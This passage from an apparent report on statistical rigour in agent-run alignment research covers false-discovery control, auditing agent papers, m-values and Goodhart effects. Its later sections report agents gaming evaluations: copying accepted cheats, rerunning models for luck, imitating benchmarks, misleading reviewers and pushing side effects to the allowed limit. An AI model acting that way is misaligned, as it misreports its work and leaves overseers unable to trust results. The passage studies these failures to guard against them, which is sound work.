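The tests of DISCO covered two text tasks and three image tasks, such as finding dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. None concerned deception or another misbehaviour. Each finding was tested again on 100 new queries and counted as confirmed if *p* was 0.05 or less. The share of false findings was also estimated by doubling the share whose new *p*-value was above 0.5, since a false finding has an even chance of landing there. This estimate is often lower than the share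 that went unconfirmed, because a small real effect can miss the 0.05 threshold.

| Method | Text: reported | Confirmed | False rate | Images: reported | Confirmed | False rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target describes itself | 7.5 | 1.0 | 93% | 8.1 | 3.6 | 67% |
| Investigator agent with a research log | 7.5 | 4.0 | 27% | 8.1 | 3.5 | 53% |
| The same agent with eBH | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2% | 2.7 | 2.4 | 10% |
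| Search in rounds, *K* fixed beforehand | 4.7 | 4.4 | 1% | 4.3 | 4.1 | under 1% |
| DISCO | 7.4 | 7.1 | under 1% | 7.1 | 6.9 | 1% |
| Separate e-value test for each hypothesis | 8.4 | 7.9 | 1% | 6.1 | 5.9 | 1% |

The figures are averages per run with a target of 10%. DISCO confirmed more than 1.5 times as many patterns as the same kind of search with *K* fixed beforehand. Hiding the evidence from the selecting model did not reduce the number of confirmed patterns. On the text tasks, the version of DISCO that hid the e-values confirmed 8.9 patterns, while a version that showed the model the exact e-values confirmed 5.3 and had a weaker guarantee.

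In the last row, testing each hypothesis separately at the 10% level, with no correction for the number of tests, did about as well as DISCO. The theory would not lead us to expect this, but it probably happened because real patterns were common in these tasks. Suppose an agent tests 100 hypotheses, detects 80% of the real patterns and wrongly accepts 10% of the rest. If 50 are real, it reports on average 40 true findings and 5 false ones, so 11% of its findings are false. If only 5 are real, it reports 4 true findings and 9.5 false ones, so 70% are false. In simulations where real patterns were sparse, the uncorrected method exceeded its target rate of false findings, while DISCO did not. Serious misbehaviour in a well-trained model is presumably rare, so an audit for deception would need the correction more than these tasks did.

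The confirmation step also has a weakness. The same models ran both the search and the check, including building the automatic grader, so the check could miss a misunderstanding from the search.

### When each finding changes the next test

An agent that improves a training method builds each version on the last, so one false finding affects every later version. Guo's procedure tests each new version before it replaces the old one. The agent must freeze the new version before collecting the evidence for this test. It then compares the two versions in every setting the team named beforehand, such as lying under pressure and everyday requests, and calculates an e-value for each setting. Only the smallest e-value counts, so a gain in one setting cannot offset a loss in another.

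The e-value has to exceed 1/(αγ(*R* + 1)), where γ is this test's share of the budget and *R* is the number of versions accepted so far. With the shares from the earlier example and α = 5%, if the agent had already accepted three versions, the tenth would need an e-value of 550. Guo shows that a threshold of 20 is too low for a long search. In a simulation of 500 tests in which no version was a real improvement, a gate with a fixed threshold accepted at least one version in 99.9% of runs.

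Guo's simulations also show the effects of two easy mistakes. The first was to choose the best of 64 variants by looking at the deciding evidence, then reuse that evidence to accept it. This raised the false acceptance rate from 0.05% to 3.8%, which is still below the 5% that a threshold of 20 allows because the test was very conservative. Collecting fresh evidence for the chosen variant lowered the rate to 0.06%. The second mistake was to treat closely related observations as separate bets, which produced a false acceptance 73% of the time, compared with 1.3% when each cluster counted as one bet. If a benchmark contains ten rewordings of every request, each request should therefore count as one bet.

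In Guo's main simulation, the gate accepted no false improvements in 5,000 runs, but it accepted at most 25% of the real ones. A plain comparison of average gains accepted 87% of the real improvements in the same two settings, with a false discovery rate of 3.4%, and produced a better final model. These were small synthetic searches, so the results may differ for a real agent.

In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026), agents rewrite their own prompts, memory and workflows, and a gate decides which updates to accept. The gate counts an update as unacceptable only if it lowers the score by at least a set margin. A language model decides beforehand how much of the budget to allocate to each update, and the guarantee holds even if those allocations are poor. The guarantee is weak with the settings used in the experiments, under which at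 most 30% of accepted updates should lower the score by 10 points or more. In practice, only 2.8% of accepted updates failed to improve the score, compared with 45.6% when agents kept anything that scored higher on validation data. Final gains were similar, at 24.8 and 23.6 points respectively. Two gates that controlled the familywise error rate accepted only three updates across all their runs, and the agents hardly improved.

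### Tests that nobody counts

A correction covers only the tests that someone counts. Suppose an agent tries 200 useless methods, logs the ten best and applies Bonferroni to those. Each of the ten then needs a p-value below 0.005, but if the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of the 200 gets there is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63%. The agent may not count the other 190 as tests if it dropped them after a glance at the scores.

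Sargsyan builds the counting of tests into the software. The agent can test a hypothesis only by calling one function, which runs the test, updates the LORD budget and returns the verdict. Code that tries to get a verdict without updating the budget will not compile. In a simulation of 2,000 hypotheses, of which 10% were true, a fixed 5% threshold gave a false discovery rate of 41%. LORD reduced that rate to 1.1%, but the share of true effects found fell from 64% to 29%.

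An agent could still compute a *p*-value elsewhere if it had the validation data. Sargsyan therefore built a sandbox where the validation files do not exist while the agent's code runs. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told to maximise its score by loading any test data it could find, every working program it wrote without the sandbox read the data file, and none did with it. The main system does not use the sandbox yet.

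Counting tests correctly does not prevent false findings if the individual tests are invalid. In one of Sargsyan's case studies, a common test that treats overlapping slices of data as independent gave *p*-values near 0.0001 or below for three changes to a classifier, and all three passed LORD's strict thresholds. A valid test on separate data gave *p*-values of 0.125 or more for each. The system also does not stop an agent from choosing a weak baseline.

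### Missed effects and wrong measures

For a safety team, missing a real problem can be worse than a false alarm, and every correction makes misses more likely. On the task of completing symmetrical drawings, DISCO confirmed about one pattern per run. The uncorrected investigator agent confirmed more than two, but it also reported many false ones. A team can reduce misses by searching with a lenient target, such as a 20% false discovery rate, and then testing each lead strictly on new questions.

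How the team describes an audit that finds nothing also matters. Zhou and colleagues distinguish whether the model has a serious weakness in any sizeable group of cases from whether this particular auditor would eventually find one. Evidence that the auditor would not find a weakness is weak evidence that none exists, unless the auditor is good enough to find any that does. For example, an agent that only asks about lies to customers could pass a model that lies about its own actions. For an auditor that is good enough, Zhou and colleagues prove that the two questions become equivalent as its budget grows.

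None of these methods can show whether the agent is measuring the right thing. In Guo's main simulation, some changes improved the development score but did harm in a second setting. An agent that tested only the development score, with a proper e-value and budget, had a false discovery rate of 62% when Guo judged its choices on both settings. Its statistics were valid for that score, but correcting for many tests does not remove a measure's bias, and neither does collecting more data.

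## Auditing a finished result

Suppose a reviewer receives a finished paper from the deception experiment, in which the agent reports that the new method cut deceptive answers from 50% to 30%. The reviewer has to decide whether the agent picked its measure because it flattered the method, and could check the paper in this order:

1. Compare the frozen plan with the report.
2. Count every run in the logs, including failed ones.
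3. Look for metrics and subsets that the agent computed but left out.
4. Rerun the result under the other defensible choices.
5. Test the trained model on a new measure.

The first three checks need only records, so they take little effort, and they may be enough to answer the question. The fourth needs the models' saved answers, and the fifth needs the models themselves. A reviewer who has only the paper can't do any of them properly.

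### Why the reviewer needs the logs

Luo and colleagues measured how much logs and code help an auditor detect faults in a research project. For each of four faults, they collected 200 projects from the two automated research systems they had studied, half with the fault and half without. An auditor running on Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each project had the fault, using either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

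| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Faults caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

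Metric misuse here means reporting the metrics that look best, and post-hoc selection means trying several methods and reporting the one with the best test score. With only the paper to go on, the auditor did about as well as guessing, which would be right half the time. That makes sense, because a paper that reports the best of twenty runs can look exactly like one that reports the only run.

Even with the logs, a flag from this auditor is weak evidence. Half of the test projects had the fault, but if only 10% of real papers misuse metrics, the auditor would flag about 34% of papers, and only 23% of those would actually misuse metrics. A pass is more useful, since it lowers the chance of misuse from 10% to about 4%. The test may also overstate the auditor's accuracy, because Luo and colleagues planted some of the faults by hand, including cases of metric misuse. Misuse is probably harder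 to catch when an agent drops a metric for its own reasons, because the agent usually writes down a plausible justification.

False alarms can be far more common on other material. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapted Luo and colleagues' auditor to check whether agent-written papers matched their code. The adapted auditor caught all 28 faulty projects, but its accuracy of 31% means it also flagged 66 of the 68 sound ones.

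Newer auditors do better. *RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) splits the job between two models from different companies. One reads the whole log in segments and proposes violations, and the other checks each proposal against the evidence and searches for anything missed. For the test, 17 human experts annotated 60 research runs, averaging about 800 steps each. RIDAR found 83.3% of the violations the experts noted, and 87.1% of the violations it reported were also in their annotations. On another 300 runs in machine learning and mathematics, it found at least one violation in 299. Almost every run would therefore fail a yes-or-no verdict, so the reviewer has to ask which violations affect the main result.

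Crude cheating is easier to spot. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), auditors from three model families each caught all five known cases of agents gaming their evaluation. But the closest evidence from alignment work is *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), in which human auditors looking for deliberate sabotage did little better than chance over 104 audits.

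### Plan, runs and report

To compare the plan with the report, the reviewer needs the frozen version of the plan, not the agent's own copy. For each difference, the reviewer can use Siow and colleagues' audit questions: Did the change come after an unfavourable result? Did it fix a demonstrated error? Did the abandoned version have finished results that the report omits? If the plan set a threshold of 5 and the report uses 6, the reviewer should ask for the result at 5, whatever the reason for the change.

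Comparing the report with the plan can miss an unfair test. Siow and colleagues distinguish changing a design after seeing results from designing a test beforehand that the method can hardly fail. In the second case the plan and the report match, so the reviewer also has to judge whether the planned test was fair.

An auditor should take the number of runs from the computing system's records, not from the agent. Suppose the paper reports five training runs for the method and five for the baseline, but the records show ten of each, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the agent kept the method's five best runs and the baseline's five worst, a method with no effect would appear to cut deception by about 4.4 points, and the difference would usually look statistically significant. The ten unreported runs may instead have crashed for innocent reasons, which the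 logs should show.

For the third check, the reviewer searches the code and output files for every metric, filter and subset. *ARIS* (2026) describes a system in which a second model reviews an agent's work. The paper has a useful list of problems to look for, including reporting only the best seed, describing metrics that the code defines but never runs, and dividing a score by a quantity taken from the model's own predictions.

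Counting the questions in the results is a quick way to find a missing subset. If a benchmark has 500 questions and the results cover only 430, a reported deception rate of 30% means the treated model gave 129 deceptive answers. If it also deceived on 60 of the 70 missing questions, its rate on the full benchmark was 189 out of 500, or 38%.

The reviewer should also confirm that any robustness check was run on the result the paper reports. In one of Siow and colleagues' cases, an agent combined several image classifiers and reported that its chosen core appeared in more than 90% of 40 repeated selections. The log showed that one model had appeared in 38 of the 40 and two others in 25 and 22. The agent had then added a fourth model without repeating the check.

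*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) compared audits of claims made by three research agents and found that auditors were less accurate for the two agents with less structured records. A team that expects an audit should therefore have its software link every number in the report to the run that produced it.

### Rerunning the result

The reviewer should first check that the code gives the reported number, though a match alone proves little. Shen and colleagues examined 96 projects by agents that try to improve published machine-learning methods. The reported numbers were reproduced in 33 projects, but in 8 of those the code contradicted the paper. In another case, the paper credited an improvement to one technique while the code used a different one. A failed rerun does not necessarily mean that the result was false, either. One project could not be fully repeated because its model file was actually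 a web page.

The reviewer can next check how much the result depends on choices that the agent could have made differently. One way is a specification curve, which Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson developed for research by humans. The reviewer runs every defensible combination of those choices, sorts the results from lowest to highest and plots each with its confidence interval. A grid underneath marks the choices behind each result. A reader can then see whether the reported result is typical, whether any combination reverses it, and which choices change it most.

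Miao and colleagues plotted such a curve for their question about immigration and support for the welfare state, using 4,392 analyses of the same data. The estimated effect was negative in 71% of the analyses and positive in the rest. At the median, support fell by 0.17 percentage points for each one-point rise in the immigrant share. An agent could have reported a significant effect in either direction.

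### The m-value and Agentic Bootstrap

Miao and colleagues turn a result's position on the curve into a number, the m-value. It is the probability that a defensible analysis path on the same data gives a result at least as extreme as the reported one. If *t* is the reported result and *T* is the result of a path drawn at random from the defensible ones, then

*m* = 2 × min{P(*T* ≤ *t*), P(*T* ≥ *t*)}

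The factor of two accounts for results being extreme in either direction, as in a two-sided *p*-value. A *p*-value concerns how results would vary if researchers repeated the same analysis on new data, while an m-value concerns how they would vary across defensible analyses of the same data. If researchers actually picked at random from those analyses, 5% of their m-values would be below 0.05.

People rarely record the analyses they dropped, so Miao and colleagues' method, Agentic Bootstrap, uses AI agents to produce them:

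1. A language model writes short descriptions of researchers with opposing beliefs and one with no stated belief.
2. Twenty agents take each role and fit 100 models each, in rounds as before. With three roles, that makes about 6,000 analyses.
3. Software logs every analysis, including those the agents would never have reported.
4. The analyses go through the same repair and review as the agents' final reports did. On the immigration question, 4,392 passed.
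5. The m-value is twice the share of the remaining results that lie at least as far out as the reported one, on the same side.

The 60 agent runs cost about $100, and their analyses can be reused for every published claim on that question. Miao and colleagues used them to judge 897 analyses by 42 human teams. Of these, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5% of the agents' distribution, and 1.8% in the most extreme 1%. Among the statistically significant human analyses, 40% fell in the most extreme 5%, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant analyses.

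Miao and colleagues take this as a sign of substantial selective reporting. That may be right, but about 20% of the human analyses used types of statistical model that the agents never tried. Some human results could therefore be extreme simply because people and agents work differently.

### A small example

For the deception experiment, suppose the reviewer accepts two metrics, five thresholds, two ways of counting refusals and two baselines. That makes 40 paths, and the reviewer can run them all on the saved answers. The drops in deception come out as follows:

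| Drop in deceptive answers | Number of paths |
|---|---|
| Below 0 (deception rose) | 5 |
| 0 to under 5 points | 14 |
| 5 to under 10 points | 12 |
| 10 to under 15 points | 5 |
| 15 to under 20 points | 2 |
| 20 points or more | 2 |

The agent reported a drop of exactly 20 points, and one other path gives a larger drop. Two of the 40 paths therefore give a drop at least as large as the reported one, so the two-sided value is *m* = 2 × 2/40 = 0.10. A one-sided value of 0.05 is also reasonable, since the agent was clearly aiming for a drop. The median drop is a little over 5 points, and the reviewer should ask the agent to report it beside the 20.

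With 40 paths, the m-value can't be lower than 0.05 for a result that is itself one of the paths. If the 40 were a random sample from a much larger set, the estimate of 0.10 would also have a standard error of about 0.07. The hundred analyses from one agent run are less informative than a hundred independent ones, because they build on each other. Miao and colleagues therefore calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole runs.

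### Which paths count, and who draws them

The m-value depends heavily on which paths the reviewer accepts. Suppose both large drops came from paths that count refusals as honest and compare against the untouched model. If the reviewer accepts only paths that count refusals as honest, 20 paths remain and *m* rises from 0.10 to 0.20. If the reviewer instead accepts only the neutral-training baseline, no remaining path reaches 20 points and *m* falls to 0. An agent could also raise *m* from 0.10 to 2 × 12/50 = 0.48 by adding ten near-copies of its own analysis to the set. The reviewer should therefore choose the set, preferably before seeing the results.

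Experts may not agree on that set. The human experts who reviewed the agents' final reports had an agreement score of only 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The choice of agent seems to matter less. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the immigration distribution with Codex running on GPT-5.4, the two versions agreed on whether *m* was below 0.05 for 93% of the human analyses. But both sets of agents had the same instructions, so this doesn't show what would happen with different roles or a different list of choices to vary.

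A more basic objection is that the extreme result may come from the best analysis. Suppose a method halves harmful answers from 10% to 5%, and the reviewer runs 50 paths that differ only in the judge. Forty-nine judges make as many mistakes as the MLCommons ensemble described earlier, so they measure a drop of about 2.3 points. The fiftieth catches 85.1% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1.1% of harmless ones, so it measures a drop of 4.2 points. An agent that reports the fiftieth gets *m* = 2 × 1/50 = 0.04, although its result is the closest to the true drop of 5 points. If all 50 judges shared one bias, a false result could fall in the middle of the curve with an m-value near 1.

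A small m-value is therefore a reason to ask why the agent chose that path and whether that reason predates the results. If the team fixed the judge before seeing any results because that judge agreed best with human labels, the agent did not select it for its result. Readers should still know that most alternatives gave a smaller effect, since they may not share the team's confidence in that judge.

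### Testing on a new measure

If every path on the curve shares a bias, only a second measure with different faults can expose it. This check should come last because it takes the most resources and because the measure is no longer new once the agent has seen its score.

Reviewers can report selectively too. Suppose the method works, and each new measure has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A reviewer who tries five independent measures has a 67% chance of finding at least one that misses it, and could then report only that failure. Before running anything, the reviewer should name one measure and the smallest drop that would count as confirmation.

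### When agents share a leaderboard

An audit of one paper may not be enough when agents work in teams. The nine agents in Wen and colleagues' study shared their findings and code, and a leaderboard likewise shows each agent which entries have succeeded. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how cheating spreads in such a setting, using programming problems rather than alignment experiments. One visible test in each problem accepted only a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code just to pass that test, and to report any task they couldn't complete.

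Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and behavior varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

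Catching the cheat afterwards reduced copying but did not stop it. When a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that agents copy because acceptance looks like permission and because the record supplies working code. A rejection removes the apparent permission, but agents can still see the code.

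Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are weak evidence of how often one would appear in a real team. An agent can defend choosing a flattering subset or threshold in a way it can't defend a forbidden cheat, so such choices might spread even more easily, though nobody has tested this.

When someone auditing a shared leaderboard finds a faulty entry, they should recheck every later entry whose agent could have seen it. Ten agents that report the same gain on the same subset may all have copied one choice, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. Replacing the agents may also help. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation. Fresh agents that received only those agents' notes cheated on 39%, close to the 32% for agents that had started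 with an empty record.

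## How far fixing the measure limits Goodhart effects

A frozen plan stops an agent from switching to a more favorable measure, but the agent can still train models until one scores well on the measure in the plan.

Most of the overstatement from luck comes from searching over training methods. Suppose the deception experiment has four measures of 500 questions each and 150 training methods, none of which works. If all the errors are independent, an agent that reports the highest of the 600 scores will overstate that method's true result by about 6.9 points on average. With one fixed measure, the average overstatement is still 5.9 points.

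Fixing the measure helps more against bias. If the four measures have the biases from the earlier example (−2, 0, +3 and +6 points), an agent that can choose freely will nearly always end up with the +6 measure. A team that picks before seeing any results has no such tendency, and even a random pick would have an average bias of only 1.75 points. However, training models to score well on a measure can increase its bias, and how this happens differs between the four variants of Goodhart's law.

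### The four variants under a fixed measure

Manheim and Garrabrant consider regressional Goodhart unavoidable, because any inexact measure diverges from the goal among the top scorers. A fixed measure at least makes the effect easier to estimate. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest variant to beat, since Bayes' rule supplies a correction that moves each score towards the average:

estimated gain = average + (score − average) × *V*/(*V* + *N*)

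Here *V* is the variance of the methods' true gains and *N* is the variance of the noise. If the standard deviation is 6 points for true gains and 2.24 for noise, the multiplier is 36/41, or 0.88. A method that scores 20 points above average is then probably about 17.6 points better than average. If the agent had switched measures along the way, there would be no single average or noise level to put into the formula.

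Neither this correction nor testing on fresh questions removes an error that recurs with every new set of questions, such as a judge's preference for how one method's models phrase their answers.

The damage from such errors depends on how large the rare ones are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that normally distributed errors produce only a very weak Goodhart effect. If the errors instead follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, a higher score among the top scorers tends to go with a worse result.

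A simpler constructed case shows how this can happen. Suppose true gains vary around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, and 99 methods in 100 get an accurate score. The other method uses a shortcut that adds 40 points to its score but nothing to honesty. An agent that tries 10 methods has a 10% chance of finding a shortcut, and its top-scoring method scores about 11 points on average, with a true gain of about 7. An agent that tries 150 methods has a 78% chance of finding one. Its top-scoring method scores about 36 points on average, but the average true gain falls to about 4.5. Fixing the measure would not stop the agent from selecting a shortcut, and a longer search makes that more likely.

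Extremal Goodhart can occur because people learned the relation between measure and goal from too narrow a range, or because the relation changes outside that range. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. In the deception experiment, the team might check its judge on pilot models that lie on 30% to 50% of questions. After 150 attempts, the winning model may appear to lie on 5% and may write in a way that none of the pilots did. Choosing the measure early does not help, because no such model exists yet. The team should therefore repeat the check against human labels on the winning model.

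The plan can also reduce optimization by treating the metric as a standard to meet rather than a quantity to maximize, as Manheim (2018) suggests in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*. For example, the plan could require a method to cut deception by 20 points, with side effects used to choose among the methods that do. Manheim also warns that people turn limits into targets. When regulators capped the hours that airline crews could work, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible.

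Causal Goodhart is easy to miss in pilot data. Among existing models, those that resist pressure on a benchmark may also lie less to users, because general honesty training causes both. If an agent trains a model on benchmark-style conversations, the score can rise without changing what the model tells users. A strong correlation across existing models is no evidence against this. To test for it, the team would have to train models to score well and check whether they also lie less elsewhere. The score alone will not reveal the problem, since according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, causal Goodhart should look much like the regressional kind in that paper's experiments.

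A fixed measure can be worse than none against a strategic agent, because the agent knows exactly what to aim at. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the story of a colonial government in India that paid for dead cobras, and people then bred cobras to collect the reward. Manheim's remedies include keeping metrics secret, choosing some of their weights at random and settling part of the metric after everyone has acted. Settling part of the metric afterwards seems to conflict with preregistration, since the team could choose it after seeing the results. Manheim proposes specifying the random draw in advance to solve this.

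For the deception experiment, someone outside the team could choose five hidden benchmarks and publish a hash of the list. After the agent submits its model, a random draw picks two of them. This prevents the agent from training for the test and the team from picking the two benchmarks with the best results. Manheim points out that secrecy weakens as people see what earns a reward, so it works best for a metric that is used once and then replaced.

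### Ten alignment failures with fixed benchmarks

Chen and colleagues provide the best test of these arguments in alignment work, because people set every measure before agents optimized hard against it. Each of the ten alignment failures had three to five scored benchmarks. The agents knew the benchmarks' names and the untrained model's scores, but never saw the test questions.

They tried to maximize the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed on each benchmark. For three benchmarks, that is the cube root of the product, and it is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the three gaps has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%, so it loses to a method that closes 60% of each. A trick that works on only one benchmark therefore raises the score little. The geometric mean also limits how much luck can raise the score. With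 three independent benchmarks of 200 questions each and a baseline of 50%, the best of 150 useless methods would score about 10%, compared with 19% on a single benchmark.

An agent wrote a short paper on its method before training a model, and the system froze the paper before any result existed. One monitor checked the code for forbidden data, and another checked that the code matched the paper. The agent could not invent a new rationale after seeing the results, but it could still win with whichever of 150 frozen papers scored best by chance.

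The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap.

| Alignment failure | Gap closed | Hidden benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Text adventures that set rewards against ethics |
| Deception | 82% | Scenarios with new incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions planted in data) | 79% | Planted instructions during tool use |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | An unseen type of jailbreak with a different grader |
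| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people in new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Questions on a regulation left out of the scored set |
| Power seeking | 41% | Unseen games from a scored benchmark |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking whether summaries match their sources |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | False premises, with repeated pushback |

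These percentages are somewhat too high because each is the best of many noisy scores. Taking the best score also favors the agents in Chen and colleagues' comparison with 28 human researchers, who could not revise their ideas after a test.

The hidden benchmarks are better evidence. On them, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model for all ten failures. If the methods had no effect and the ten results were independent, the chance of this would be about one in a thousand. The evidence is weaker for privacy and power seeking, because their hidden questions came from a benchmark that also supplied scored questions. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than those the agents trained.

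The last check was Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behavior in another. A judge then rates the worst behavior from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. For each failure, Chen and colleagues picked the leading method with the best score on the hidden benchmark to use for Petri and for the larger models. Because the benchmark was now part of the selection, Petri served as the independent check. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and conversation length.

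### When agents optimize a single benchmark

An appendix to the same study shows that the results depended on using several benchmarks. One team of agents worked on prompt injection with only one scored benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on the two others from the main study's scored set. Chen and colleagues conclude that the method had learned surface features of one benchmark.

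However, the same method closed 69.4% of the gap on InjecAgent, the hidden benchmark for prompt injection in the main study. Anyone who checked the method only on InjecAgent would have concluded that it generalized well, so a single hidden benchmark can miss poor generalization.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team scored on a different benchmark. In the three teams, the median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap on the team's own benchmark. When each team's winning method was tested on three benchmarks it had never seen, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. The teams had fixed measures and could not see the test questions, yet almost none of the improvement carried over. This looks like causal or extremal Goodhart, since luck with the questions would not explain such large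 gains on one benchmark and almost none on the others.

Chen and colleagues then audited methods from different places on two of the main leaderboards, with 100 Petri conversations for each method.

| Place on the leaderboard | Petri score, deception | Petri score, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
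| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the leaderboard. On deception, the top-ranked method was no safer than the middle one, and the lowest-ranked method was worse than no training even though its benchmark score had improved. This fits the weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless but not harmful.

There are only four methods for each of two failures, so other explanations are possible. Chen and colleagues suggest that such small models may be unable to behave much better, or that returns may be diminishing but not yet zero. Either way, the team could have picked any deception method from the upper half of the leaderboard and lost little measurable safety. That supports Manheim's advice to set a standard and then use other criteria to choose among the methods that meet it.

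### Cheating and searching up to the limit

A monitor read the agents' full records, and a second review confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, the agent built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer who approved methods. Some methods fall into more than one category. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

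Most of the cheating was therefore an attempt to exploit noise, as one would expect when agents can't change the measure or see the questions. The cheating probably inflated the results less than the permitted search did. The 2.4% figure could be too low, because it leaves out any cheating the monitor missed. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its reasoning, though future models may not.

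The agents also used the leeway the rules allowed. To pass the capability check, a trained model's confidence interval on each of three tests had to overlap the untrained model's. The instruction-following test had 200 questions, so a model would fail it only if its score dropped by more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores on that test fell for all ten winning methods, and five of them fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be noise, but ten out of ten is hard to attribute to chance, even though the results are not fully independent because they share test questions and some share a base model. Anthropic's statement that Claude found fixes "without degrading capabilities" is therefore too strong. Chen and colleagues more accurately describe the check as ruling out a collapse but not a decline.

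The same thing happened with refusals in a larger experiment. Twelve agents spent seven days training a model with 32 billion parameters to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior at once, with Petri as the score. The system rejected any model that refused harmless requests significantly more often than the original. The highest-scoring model reached 48.0 but was rejected for refusing too much, and the best model that passed scored 21.6. Of 73 rejections, 69 involved refusals. This check clearly worked, since without it a much less helpful model would have won. But the winner only just passed, with the lower end of its confidence interval exactly on the limit. In a parallel run on a model with 72 billion parameters, the winner passed by 0.001 on a ten-point scale.

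A fixed limit curbs extremal Goodhart only on the side effects that someone thought to list, and an agent may still cause losses right up to the limit. The team should set each limit at the largest loss it would accept, and use enough questions to detect a loss of that size.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. This training closed 65% of the gap on Petri in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. Here Petri was the target of the search, so it could no longer serve as an independent check, and the comparison probably favors the agent's model. The result is still more encouraging than that of the earlier weak-to-strong study, whose method brought no clear gain in production training.

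### An agent that never questioned its metric

In Chen and colleagues' study, people had checked the benchmarks beforehand. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a search whose metric turned out to be poor. The search was for Amazon's book recommendations, not alignment. An agent had to sort millions of books into a hierarchy of clusters, and its main metric was a weighted average of how similar the books within a cluster were at three levels.

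The agent found that it could raise this number by making more and smaller clusters. At the deeper levels, many clusters shrank to a single book, which is perfectly similar to itself but no use to a customer browsing. The team restricted the number of levels and added a metric for usability. Even so, in 15 runs with more than 150 experiments, the agent never met the targets for similarity, genre and cluster size at the same time.

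Chandran and colleagues call this metric fixation, because the agent never asked whether the metric was right, the targets were achievable or the trade-offs made sense. This is weaker evidence about the agent's judgment than it sounds, since they had barred the agent from changing the evaluation and raising doubts would not have improved its score. The restriction also did some good. An agent that could relax a target might have declared success. Instead, repeated failure against fixed targets convinced the team that the conflict was real, and a person then designed a fix outside the model.

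A second agent in the same project did notice something its metric left out. Its task was to improve recommendations on a fixed test, but its instructions included statistics on the data. These showed that about 83% of the books had no purchase history and were therefore missing from the system. Without being asked, the agent added a fallback based on the books' text, which increased coverage 5.8 times. This suggests that the team can take an easy precaution by showing the agent data on what the measure omits and giving it somewhere to report doubts, while leaving the decision to people.

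Chandran and colleagues found three practices that helped, though none solved the problem: reporting several metrics, explaining to the agent why each one matters, and having people review the results between runs.

### Alignment tasks without a trustworthy measure

Some alignment questions have no good measure to fix. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that nobody can safely give a very capable model the chance to do serious harm to see whether it does. Researchers have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and readings of a model's internal activity, and then judge how much these reveal about the stronger model. They can't check that judgment against a known answer, and they may get it wrong in systematic ways.

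Agents could make such errors harder to find. If people train agents on human approval, the remaining errors will mostly be ones that reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that a person would not think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it. Bowkis and colleagues expect the harm to grow once agents invent their own alignment measures, because a flaw in a measure then affects every later study that optimizes it.

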